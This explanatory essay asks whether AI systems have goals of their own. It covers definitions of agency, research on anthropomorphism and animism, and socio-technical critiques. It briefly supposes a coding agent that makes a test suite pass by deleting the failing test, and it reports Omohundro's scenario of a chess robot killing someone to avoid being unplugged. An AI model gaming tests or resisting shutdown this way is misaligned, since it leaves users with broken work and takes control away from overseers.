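# Are AI systems agents with goals of their own? The case against, and what it means for AI alignment

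## What does it mean to say that an AI system has a goal?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) sell products they call agents, and safety researchers write about what these agents want, plan and pursue. Critics in the philosophy of technology and in science and technology studies, which examines how societies make and use technology, object that AI systems are artefacts that people build and run. On this view, it is a mistake to speak of the systems' own goals, and some critics call doing so a new animism.

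The dispute bears on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, or in accordance with human values. Much writing on alignment describes the danger as a machine with the wrong goal. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot easily interrupt should make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want (quoted in Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021, *The Challenge of Value Alignment*). His wording places the purpose inside the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review for policymakers, defines alignment more cautiously, without mentioning goals, as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

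Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely to have effects as a falling rock does. People disagree about what a thing needs in order to act. A goal is an outcome that a system works to bring about, adjusting its behaviour when circumstances change.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a computer program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the model text from across the internet, and at each point it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A training algorithm then computes an error, called the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. For example, if the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the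 loss at that point is about 0.69. If it had given "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11. The algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this for billions or trillions of examples.

The result is a base model, which continues text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that, without further training, such a model tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful ones. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, sorts post-training methods into three kinds. In the simplest, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers. In preference tuning, human annotators compare or rank outputs, and developers usually train a second model, called a "reward model", to predict those preferences and score new outputs. In the third,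 an ordinary program scores the outputs. It might run a test on a piece of code or check a sum against the known answer.

The reward is a numerical score that the training procedure uses to strengthen the behaviour that preceded it. The everyday sense of the word is misleading here, since nobody gives the model anything. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the weights are updated by the same calculation as in ordinary text prediction, except that the contribution of each response the model generated is multiplied by its reward. In the simplest version, a response with a reward of 2 contributes twice as much to the update as it would with a reward of 1, and a response with a reward of 0 contributes nothing. Researchers disagree about whether this process produces anything in the network that should be called a goal.

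The product that people use contains more than the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of ChatGPT, a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Developers also write extra software around the model, called "scaffolding". This software turns a language model into a language-model agent by running it in a loop with tools, so that its text output triggers actions and the results return to it as input.

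When a programmer types "fix the login bug", the scaffolding passes that sentence to the model, along with a list of available commands. The model's output names one of them, perhaps a command to open a file. The scaffolding executes it, adds the file's contents to the text so far, and runs the model again on the longer text. The next output might be an edit, and the one after that a command to run the tests. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) uses this pattern as a working definition of an agent, which "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In an explanation reprinted by the website Conffab, Willison says that "to achieve a goal" means the loop has a stopping condition. Plenty of software has a stopping condition, including a program that counts to ten and halts, and nobody thinks that program is trying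 to reach ten.

### The same words in different disciplines

Computer scientists have never agreed on how much the word "agent" should imply. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, set out seven definitions. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes thermostats. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser required in 1997 that an agent act "in pursuit of its own agenda", while Michael Wooldridge wrote in 1999 that agents act "in order to meet their design objectives". The critics care about this difference between an agent's own agenda and the objectives it was designed to meet. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) lists some stricter early definitions, under which an agent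 had to be benevolent or never knowingly communicate a falsehood.

Newer definitions of an agent mostly concern what the software can do unattended. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) requires an agent to keep memory across interactions and pursue goals it "has been given". Under this definition, a system that remembers, adapts and chooses its own steps towards a user's objective is an agent, but a language model without memory is not. OpenAI's press material, which Willison cites as an example of a vague definition, defines an agent as a system that can work independently on the user's behalf.

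Philosophers usually mean something stronger by "agent" than engineers do. The view that Fourie (2026) calls standard in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* is that agency requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that cause intentional action. On this view, a goal is something the agent desires. Some philosophers go further and reserve a fuller kind of agency for beings that can reflect on their own desires and govern themselves accordingly. Functionalists don't require mental states and treat agency as a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise say that their account doesn't require humanlike mental states. An engineer can therefore call a product an agent and a philosopher can deny that it is one, even if they agree on all the facts about it.

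In law and economics, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) points out that such an agent serves someone else's purpose. Lawyers also distinguish legal personhood from legal agency, which discussions of AI tend to merge. In Fourie's summary, legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights and duties, while legal agency is the capacity to create them by one's own actions. A newborn has legal personhood but not legal agency, while a corporation has both. Software that works for a user functions like a legal agent, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, but nothing in the technical definition of an agent makes it a legal person.

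Sociologists and organisation theorists often start from a bigger unit than the AI system. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* observes that social scientists use agency to explain socio-technical systems, meaning a technology together with the people, organisations, labour and rules that make it work. On this view, the firm as a whole, including its software, may be what has goals and plans.

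"Autonomous" also has more than one meaning. In engineering, it means operating without human supervision. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), for example, cites a definition that requires a system to need little or no human intervention after deployment. In philosophy, it means acting on purposes or principles of one's own. Crook adds the test of whether a system initiates action without an outside prompt, and applies it to the software that recommends videos on a site like YouTube. The recommender works without supervision but chooses videos only when a user visits, and Crook rates its autonomy low to moderate and its goal-directedness high.

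### Four systems and four candidates for a goal

An AI system's "goal" can mean at least four things: what its designer wanted, what the training procedure measured, what the user asked for, or some feature of the system itself. These are easiest to tell apart by looking at particular machines.

| System | Designer's aim | Training objective | User's instruction | Something in the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
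| Thermostat | A device that keeps rooms comfortable | None | The dial, at 65°F | The mechanism that compares the dial with the temperature and closes the switch |
| Chess engine | A program that beats strong players | None if programmers wrote the rules by hand; otherwise, typically, a reward for winning | "Analyse this position" | A function that scores positions, and a search for the move with the best score |
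| Chat model | A helpful product that people will pay for | Low prediction error, then high reward | "Explain this tax form" | Perhaps learned patterns that steer many conversations towards one outcome |
| Coding agent | A product that completes programming tasks | As for the chat model, with rewards for code that passes tests | "Fix the login bug" | The instruction and any written plan, which the loop feeds back in; perhaps learned patterns too |

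For the thermostat, the candidates for its goal hardly differ. The temperature the user wants, 65 degrees, is also the setting inside the device, and anyone can open the case and find it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett shows in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that the vocabulary of mind can still be stretched to describe the thermostat as perceiving that the room is too cold, wanting it warmer, and thinking that closing the switch will help.

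Chess computers are the classic example of machines described as having goals. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished several ways of predicting what a machine will do. Someone taking the design stance predicts a system's behavior from what its makers designed it to do, as when a typist expects the bell to ring near the margin. Someone taking the intentional stance predicts it by ascribing beliefs and desires to the system, as when a player works out the best move available to a chess computer and expects that one. Whether success at this kind of prediction is all there is to having a goal is much contested.

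One can point to the lines of code that a chess engine uses to score positions, but a chat model has no such lines. In the standard textbook account of reinforcement learning (training by reward), as summarised by Gabriel and Ghazavi, the reward signal given to an agent "defines its goal". That definition is useful for writing algorithms, but it does not show that a finished model represents or seeks reward. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers "reduce training loss" the obvious candidate for a language model's drive, but finds it too abstract to expect it to be part of the model's psychology. For animals, feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are safe guesses.

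The coding agent shows why the differences matter. Suppose training rewarded code that passed its tests, and in use the system "fixes" the login bug by deleting the test that detected it. The test suite now passes, but the user still has the bug. The developers may have measured the wrong thing, or the system may have the wrong goal, and alignment researchers have a term for each diagnosis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "goal misspecification" to mean that the objective the developers specified was an imperfect stand-in for the one they intended. A critic who thinks machines have no goals can accept this diagnosis, since both objectives belong to people. "Goal misgeneralisation" means that a trained system competently pursues the wrong outcome in circumstances unlike its training. This diagnosis requires the learned system itself to have something that counts as a goal, in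 the sense given in the last column of the table.

Few critics deny that AI systems have derived purposes, which a thing has only because its makers or users give them to it. Most of the argument is over intrinsic purposes, which belong to a thing in its own right and which critics say AI systems lack. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes an intermediate position, concluding that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and reflects only how well an observer's formal model fits the system.

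### Animism, anthropomorphism and consciousness

When used as a criticism, "animism" has the narrow meaning of treating things as alive and moved by a will of their own. Many anthropologists use the word differently and without reproach. Anthropomorphism means describing something non-human in terms of human traits, thoughts or feelings. The two overlap, but Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that one can regard a river or a machine as animate without crediting it with a human psychology. One can also anthropomorphise something without thinking it is alive, as an engineer does when calling a program "confused".

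Whether an AI system has goals is a separate question from whether it is conscious. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds separate agency (planning, self-control, communication) from experience (pain, pleasure, hunger), and Freire and colleagues stress that attributing agency to something does not automatically mean attributing experience to it. Dennett too ascribed goals to the chess computer "independently of" any view about its consciousness. Some philosophers do make consciousness a condition of agency, but that claim needs an argument and can't simply be built into the definition. The review also reports that few experts think present systems are conscious. About 3 per cent of philosophers in a 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards that view, and in a later survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the probability of AI with subjective experience in 2024 was 1 per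 cent. Someone who shares that scepticism can still think that a coding agent has goals.

### Three claims that critics run together

People who reject talk of AI agents may be making any of three claims. The psychological claim is that people attribute more agency to AI systems than the systems have. The philosophical claim is that the systems lack agency. The political claim is that attributing agency to software hides the people responsible for what it does. People often make these claims together, and they are easy to mistake for a single argument, but each can be true while the other two are false. There are familiar cases of all three that don't involve computers.

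Cats are agents on most accounts, but their owners still over-attribute mental states to them, such as spite and elaborate schemes. When a cat breaks a neighbour's vase, people still hold its owner responsible. So the psychological claim, that people over-attribute mental states, can be true even when the thing is an agent and nobody is confused about who is responsible for it.

If we grant that a thermostat lacks agency, only the philosophical claim is true of it. People who joke that it "thinks it's freezing in here" don't believe that it thinks, and a tenant in a cold flat complains to the landlord.

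A corporation illustrates the political claim. The philosopher Christian List, whose work Fourie reviews, argues that firms really are goal-directed agents and that their behaviour makes no sense otherwise. Others, such as Manuel Velasquez, reply that a firm has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. If List is right, a headline saying that a bank misled its customers correctly attributes agency to the bank, without exaggerating it, but still leaves out the executives who approved the sales script.

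The claims are independent, with one exception. If AI systems have no agency, then anyone who sincerely attributes agency to them is over-attributing it, so proving the philosophical claim would also prove part of the psychological one. The reverse does not hold, because experiments on users can show how readily people see agency in a machine but not that it is absent. Finding out whether the word "agent" shields anyone from blame would require looking at contracts, court cases and company statements.

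## Why do people see intentions in machines?

Psychologists studied how readily people see agency in lifeless things long before companies sold AI agents. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The shapes were pieces of cardboard that the film-makers moved slightly between exposures.

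The first group, 34 women, only had to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, but even she called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living beings, nearly always people, though two chose birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a woman, she escapes with the smaller man, and the bigger one smashes the walls of his house in a rage.

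Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 viewers to treat the shapes as people, so it means little that they all did. Their agreement on the details is more telling. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive, a bully or something similar, and 33 thought the disc entered the house to get away from the fight. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied far more, and one viewer produced an allegory about Man, Woman, Evil and Fate. So the second group's consistent story came largely from the pattern of movement, not just from the viewers' imaginations.

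People can describe a triangle as a bully without believing that it is one. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chases" in their own summary of the film because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. The viewers were also partly right to see a purpose in the chase, since somebody had planned it. But they attributed that purpose to the cardboard shapes instead of the film-makers, and critics think people make roughly the same mistake about chatbots.

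### ELIZA

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that held typed conversations by rearranging the user's own words. A keyword in the user's sentence triggered one rule that split the sentence into parts and another that built a reply from those parts. If the user typed "It seems that you hate me", the program found "you" and "me", kept the word between them, and printed "What makes you think I hate you". Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, who can keep a conversation going by asking questions, without showing any knowledge of the world.

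Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on his program ELIZA for months. According to the account quoted by The Open University, she asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Smithsonian Magazine quotes his later conclusion that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Her request is weak evidence for that, because people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them. Weizenbaum also reported in 1966 that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. But believing that a person is typing the replies is a different mistake from believing that a program has a mind.

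The "ELIZA effect" is now the usual name for reading more understanding into a program than its workings justify. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose work Freire and colleagues discuss, point out that the impression of understanding soon fades with ELIZA but lasts through long conversations with current language models.

### When people attribute minds, and when they don't

Freire and colleagues recount an evolutionary explanation from the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie and the psychologist Justin Barrett, who argued that natural selection made people over-sensitive to signs of agents because mistaking a bush for a predator is far less harmful than mistaking a predator for a bush. Suppose that missing a predator is a thousand times as harmful as running away for nothing. Then running is the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above about one in a thousand.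 This is a good argument that selection favours jumpy behaviour, but a weaker one that it favours false beliefs, since an animal can run from a rustle without being convinced that anything is there.

The evolutionary story also doesn't explain why people treat a machine as a character on one occasion and as an appliance on another. In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain this variation. The first is how easily something brings human beings to mind, for example because it has a voice or eyes. The second is the need to explain and predict behaviour, which is stronger when a computer keeps crashing than when it works. The third is the desire for company. The theory predicts that people will anthropomorphise less when these factors are weak.

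Conversation is a particularly strong cue of the first kind. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which infants of 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur. The box replied in beeps that varied like speech. The infants responded to it as an agent, even though it looked like nothing they knew.

Recent evidence also supports the third factor. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants with a stronger desire to connect with others tended to anthropomorphise the chatbot more. This finding is a correlation, because the researchers randomised which activity people did, not how much they wanted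 to connect.

### What people say about language models

People asked directly what language models can do give less extravagant answers than the ELIZA story suggests. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) surveyed 410 US adults in mid-2024. Asked to rate from 1 to 100 whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences, 43 per cent chose 1, the lowest score. The other 57 per cent allowed at least some possibility, but the median answer across the whole sample was only 6. Ratings were much higher for the ten items on abilities such as planning, choosing and deciding, which averaged 59, than for feelings such as hope, fear and guilt, which averaged 12.

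Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, asked 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to rate language models on 40 capacities, from 1 to 7. They then grouped the capacities that people tended to rate alike. Intentions, beliefs and free will were grouped with feelings under the label "emotional", and this group averaged 1.75, while reasoning, remembering and similar capacities averaged 4.60. Most participants were willing to call the model a capable reasoner, but few credited it with purposes.

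Their answers depended on how someone had just described the technology. Before the survey, some participants watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the rest saw no video. The companion video raised both the emotional ratings (2.15, against 1.62 in the other groups) and the cognitive ratings (5.00, against 4.47). The machine and tool videos did not reliably change either. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern nine months later with 604 new participants.

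A product's design also affects how much people anthropomorphize it. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports on 3,500 people in ten countries who held open-ended conversations with a chatbot. Making the chatbot more humanlike increased anthropomorphism in every country, but some features that raised trust in one country lowered it in another.

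These findings support only a moderate form of the psychological claim. A short video or a friendlier chatbot can shift what people attribute to a machine, but the shifts are small, and most people start out sceptical that machines have intentions. The participants were judging chatbots and language models in general, and someone who has watched a coding agent work alone for a day might answer differently.

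### Why knowing better may not help

People seem to treat machines socially even without believing that the machines have minds. *LLMorphism* (2026) cites Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon's finding that people apply social rules to computers they know are artificial. In one experiment from that line of research, people reviewed a computer more kindly when they gave the review on that computer than when they gave it on a different one. Technical knowledge doesn't reliably stop people from attributing minds to machines. In 2022 a Google engineer concluded that the company's conversational system LaMDA was sentient, a case that *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) cites as a warning about experts.

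In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) tries to explain why the response persists. Throughout human evolution, anything that could hold a fluent conversation was a living body that could be hungry, hurt or killed. Masks, puppets and recorded voices are only partial exceptions, because a living person is always behind them. According to Macrine, the brain therefore very strongly expects fluent, responsive talk to come from a living agent.

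The proposed mechanism comes from active inference, a theory that the brain constantly predicts the causes of what it senses and corrects itself when those predictions fail. When a chatbot replies fluently, the brain infers the cause that used to be most likely, a living speaker. The user knows that the chatbot is software, but this more reflective knowledge does not correct the quick inference. Similarly, in an optical illusion, one line can still look longer than another after you have measured both and found them equal.

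Macrine sketches an experiment to test this. Participants would use two systems running on the same language model, one that replies only in text and one that adds a synthetic voice and speaks in the first person. The researchers would first tell participants that both are language models without consciousness or understanding, and have them confirm this. They would then ask participants whether each system has a mind, and record how they behave during the conversation, such as how much they disclose about themselves and how quickly they correct or excuse an error. If Macrine's hypothesis is right, participants' stated beliefs should hardly differ between the two systems, but they should behave more socially with the one that has a voice. If their behaviour instead followed their stated beliefs, or did not differ between the systems, that would count against the hypothesis.

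Macrine also lists broader results that would count against it. People might come to attribute less agency to language models after using them for a long time, even in the middle of a conversation. More fluent models might provoke no stronger response than less fluent ones. Or teaching people about AI might reduce what they attribute to it while they are using it.

The article presents a theory but no new data, and the existing evidence is mixed. Models improved a good deal between November 2024 and August 2025, yet the participants Chen and colleagues tested in August 2025 gave *lower* ratings for cognitive capacities, 5.22 against 5.58 on the items that both surveys shared. Colombatto and colleagues also found that 43 per cent of people denied ChatGPT any consciousness, up from 33 per cent in a survey thirteen months earlier, although the two procedures differed. The evidence over shorter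 periods is less clear. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had an AI companion spent four weeks with a new one, and their view of it shifted from week to week.

Macrine can reply that questionnaires record reflective belief, while the hypothesis is about responses in the moment. But several of the studies Macrine cites in support also used questionnaires. The second experiment by Chen and colleagues is one of the few to measure relevant behaviour. Participants answered factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system, and those who had seen the machine video were less likely to go along with answers that contradicted themselves. So a few minutes of explanation affected how people used the system, though the experiment measured reliance, not whether they felt someone was there.

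The psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer offer a rival explanation, in which people who know better are not being fooled. They argue that people treat social robots as depictions of agents, much as an audience treats an actor on stage as Hamlet. Stibel and Barrett (2023), in *How cultural framing can bias our beliefs about robots and artificial intelligence*, object that there may be no clear line between artefacts and agents. Clark and Fischer could also expect a voice to make people behave more socially, because a more lifelike depiction is more absorbing, so Macrine's experiment might not settle the matter.

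### Animistic talk before chatbots

People described machines as living things long before machines could hold a conversation. In 1867 Karl Marx called the machinery of a factory a mechanical monster. In January 1983 *Time* magazine gave the personal computer the place usually held by its Man of the Year. The sociologist William Stahl studied the magazine's coverage of computers from 1979 to 1988. In *Venerating the Black Box* (1995), he reported that journalists used the language of magic and presented computers as actors in their own right. Home computers of the time could do little more than run the programs people loaded into them, so fluent conversation can't be the only reason people describe machines this way. But the journalists may not have meant it literally, and Stahl's evidence is about what they wrote, not what their readers believed.

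Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at MIT, interviewed children and adults about computers and electronic toys for *The Second Self* (1984). Some of the children argued over whether Merlin, a handheld game that played noughts and crosses, could cheat. One objection was that cheating requires knowing that you are cheating. Earlier in the century, the psychologist Jean Piaget had found that children decide whether something is alive largely by asking whether it moves by itself. The children Turkle interviewed asked about a machine's psychology instead. They had noticed that the case was hard and were looking for a rule to decide it, so they were not simply projecting life onto a toy.

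Some adults embraced the comparison with magic. In *Enchantment And Magic in Silicon Valley*, Aupers (2009) studied computing specialists who called themselves "technopagans" and saw an affinity between magic and their work. In 2014 the design theorist Betti Marenko defended the attitude in more academic terms, under the name "neo-animism". Phones and other digital devices respond to people in ways that encourage them to treat the devices as animate. Marenko thinks designers should work with that tendency instead of dismissing it as childish.

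### What anthropologists mean by animism

Critics such as the urban geographer Federico Cugurullo call the belief in AI agency animism, and they mean this as a reproach. The reproach goes back to Edward Tylor, whose *Primitive Culture* (1871) defined animism as the belief in spiritual beings. Tylor thought that early humans had mistakenly inferred the existence of such beings from experiences such as dreams and death. He saw animism as a primitive theory of the world that science would replace.

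Many anthropologists now reject this account. Nurit Bird-David, who worked with the Nayaka, a hunter-gatherer people in South India, argued in 1999 that Tylor had mistaken a way of relating to things for a theory about them. For the Nayaka, a particular stone or elephant becomes a person through their dealings with it, while other stones and elephants do not. They don't first decide that it has a spirit and then begin to treat it as a person. An old Ojibwe man in Canada had earlier expressed a similar view to the anthropologist Irving Hallowell. When Hallowell asked whether all the stones around them were alive, the man thought for a long while and answered, "No! But some are."

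Tim Ingold took the criticism further in 2006, denying that animists put life into inert objects. He argued that they understand life as the movement and growth in which everything, including people, takes shape. If Bird-David and Ingold are right, using "animist" to accuse someone of a mistake repeats a Victorian misreading of other people's lives. This is a good objection to the vocabulary, but the critics can drop the word and still make their main argument that a chatbot has no goals.

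Writers on Japan use the term "techno-animism" for a more accepting attitude to machines, which some connect with Shinto and Buddhist traditions. After Sony stopped repairing its early Aibo robot dogs, a Buddhist temple in Chiba prefecture began holding funerals for them. A repair company then used parts from those robots to fix others. The owners and technicians knew what was inside an Aibo and still paid it respect. The robotics scholar Selma Šabanović warns against treating this as an ancient national trait, since Japanese engineers and officials have helped promote the image of a country that naturally loves robots.

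Animist beliefs may affect people differently in different places. Freire and colleagues report experimental work by Nicolas Spatola and others, who asked participants to judge scenes of people interacting with robots. East Asian participants with stronger animist beliefs attributed more thought to the robots, but not more emotion. Western participants with stronger animist beliefs attributed more emotion, but not more thought.

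Some Indigenous writers start from obligations. In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to ask how AI might enter a circle of relationships that already includes animals, rivers and stones. Kite asks what people owe to the stones and metals that computers are made from. A reader could accept all of this without thinking that a language model has plans, because the essay is about how to treat the things we make rather than how to predict what they will do.

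### Does the bias show that there is no agent?

People's tendency to see agents does not show that a machine isn't one, because the same tendency helps them correctly recognise other people and dogs as agents. This argument has also come up over Barrett's theory in the study of religion. Barrett is a Christian, and he does not think that explaining why people believe in gods shows that there are none.

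The bias makes the impression of agency weaker evidence. Suppose you think a system is 50 per cent likely to be an agent, and that real agents give people the impression of agency 95 per cent of the time. If non-agents give the same impression only 10 per cent of the time, having it should raise your estimate to about 90 per cent (0.95 divided by the sum of 0.95 and 0.10). If non-agents give it 90 per cent of the time, your estimate should rise only to about 51 per cent. It should not fall below 50 per cent in either case. A very unreliable impression leaves you roughly where you started, so you have to look for other evidence.

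Scientists have also made the opposite mistake. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes how a desire for rigour and a fear of anthropomorphism led psychologists to deny that animals have complex minds. Later research found complex cognition in apes, crows, octopuses and honey bees. The parallel with AI is imperfect because language models, unlike animals, are trained on billions of sentences written by people. A model would therefore talk fluently about its plans and wishes whether or not it had any, so its conversation is worse evidence of agency than a crow's behaviour.

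Even Macrine, who thinks that users are systematically misled, credits language models with one kind of agency, "goal-directed problem-solving over representations". In Macrine's classification, they lack the biological kind, which depends on an organism keeping itself alive. On this view, users are mistaken when they feel that somebody is there, but may be right when they say that the model is working towards a solution.

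## What does it mean to call AI a socio-technical artefact?

Calling an AI system a socio-technical artefact means that people made it and that it works only in combination with other people, organisations, labour and rules. Hardly anyone disputes this. Companies that advertise their software as an autonomous worker still employ staff to train it, run it and handle complaints. But philosophers of technology and scholars in science and technology studies disagree about what this implies for agency. Some hold that only the people act. Others count the objects as actors too. Still others think that agency depends on how people treat a thing, so it can't be found by examining the thing itself.

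### Bridges and tomatoes

The political theorist Langdon Winner objected to the view that machines matter only because of the society around them. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1986) gave the example of some two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses of the time. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses had the bridges built low to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport, away from the public park at Jones Beach.

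If the story is true, the bridges kept buses out, as Moses intended, long after he had lost the power to do so himself. They would have a purpose derived from his, and we could explain why a bus can't get through without attributing a goal to the bridges. But *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) gives good reasons to doubt the story. Parkways across the United States already barred buses, with apparently one exception, and people could reach the Long Island beaches by other roads. The evidence about Moses's motive came from two interviews, one of them almost half a century after the event.

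Winner's example of the tomato harvester shows that a machine can consistently favour one group over another without the machine or its makers aiming at that result. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picks tomatoes in a single pass. Each one cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could justify. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Nobody had plotted this, and two researchers who studied the dispute concluded that the developers hadn't wanted to concentrate the industry. Likewise, a harmful pattern in what an AI system does doesn't by itself show that the system or any person had a harmful goal.

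### Latour's actors, and the people they may excuse

The French sociologist Bruno Latour went further than Winner and called objects actors. In actor-network theory, which he developed with Michel Callon, John Law and others, an actor is anything that makes a difference to what happens. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) quotes his complaint that if only intentional humans can act, "it is hard to see how a hammer, a basket, a door closer" could act. Without the door closer, somebody has to shut the door, so Latour counts it as an actor.

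He doesn't think that objects have this power by themselves. As Joerges points out, an automatic door that hinders people carrying parcels would hinder a millionaire with parcels just as much. The door's effect depends on what else is connected to it. Tools also change what people are trying to do. In *Reassembling the social*, Latour (2005) wrote that tools "always modify the goals you had in mind", and that this is what "actor" means. Someone who opens a chatbot to check the spelling of a name may end up having it write the whole letter.

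A chatbot is an actor in this sense, but so is a pencil, which Latour uses as an example in the same passage. Most philosophers distinguish acting from merely having effects, and Latour deliberately drops that distinction. His theory therefore doesn't support the claim that AI systems have goals, although people who quote it in debates about AI sometimes sound as if it does.

Critics of the theory worry about what happens to human responsibility when everything counts as an actor. The sociologist Monica Casper raised this concern in a 1994 article on what makes a fetus an agent, a question that also affects the pregnant woman. In Timaite and Castelle's summary, Casper argued that attributing agency to non-humans can deflect attention from the people who hold power.

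The anthropologist Alf Hornborg makes a similar objection in *Artifacts have consequences, not agency* (2017). He argues that scholars can expose exploitation only if they keep the distinction between subjects and objects, which actor-network theory dissolves. He draws on Karl Marx's idea of fetishism, in which people mistake a relationship between human beings for a power of a thing. Money in a savings account, for example, seems to grow on its own, though somebody has to work to pay the interest. *Submitting to Objects* extends the idea to machines, which seem productive in themselves because their owners don't see the unequal global trade that makes them affordable. A chatbot fits this description well, because its user sees a fluent answer but not what the annotators earned or where the metals in the chips came from.

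Hornborg's opponents find the word "fetishism" condescending, much as many anthropologists object to Tylor's use of "animism". They can also reply that calling an object an actor need not excuse anyone. Investigators of a bridge collapse can list a corroded bolt among the things that made a difference and still blame the inspector who signed the report. The definition of "actor" doesn't settle whether investigators actually stop at the bolt, so we would have to study how they behave.

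### Agency as an effect of arrangements

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman came to the subject in the 1980s, when she filmed people at Xerox's research centre using a photocopier with a built-in help system designed to infer their plans. The copier could detect only a few things about its users, such as which buttons they pressed, so when they misunderstood an instruction, it often continued as if they had understood it. The users took its next message as a response to what they had just done. Much of what looked like a conversation came from the users' own efforts to make sense of the machine.

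Suchman later applied this view to weapons. In *Human–machine autonomies*, Weber and Suchman (2016) examined American military plans for unmanned systems and proposed treating agency and autonomy as effects of the practices that join or separate humans and machines, rather than as attributes inside an entity. A drone that selects its own targets still depends on people who decide what counts as a target, maintain the aircraft and order the launch. Calling the drone autonomous separates the hardware from all of those people.

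This view seems close to Latour's, since both deny that agency sits inside a single thing. But Weber and Suchman insist on spelling out how humans and machines differ, while Latour treats them alike for the purpose of analysis. Weber and Suchman also hold people responsible for the arrangements they take part in, including the decision about where to draw the line.

### "Sociotechnical blindness"

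*Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), by the philosopher of computing Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio, makes the most direct case that talk of autonomous AI is misleading. Johnson and Verdicchio use two terms where most people use one. A "computational artefact" is the program, with whatever hardware it runs on. An "AI system" is the artefact together with the people and institutions that make it useful. They use "sociotechnical blindness" to mean overlooking those people and their decisions, which makes AI seem to have become what it is without human intervention.

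To show how modest machine autonomy can be, Johnson and Verdicchio imagine a program that buys shares in the best available company. When two companies tie, one version of the program asks its user which to buy, and another picks by generating a random number. The second version is more autonomous because it needs less human input while it runs, and it can surprise even the programmer. Yet nobody would say that it is free to choose as it likes. Johnson and Verdicchio think the public imagines that kind of freedom when it hears "autonomous".

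Johnson and Verdicchio mainly target a scenario by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a chess-playing robot kills a person who tries to unplug it, because it can't win games while switched off. They reply that a robot needs sensors and moving parts to kill anyone, and that somebody would have to install them. They also say that one can always trace the robot's goal back to a human designer's choice. They conclude that designers control what such machines do.

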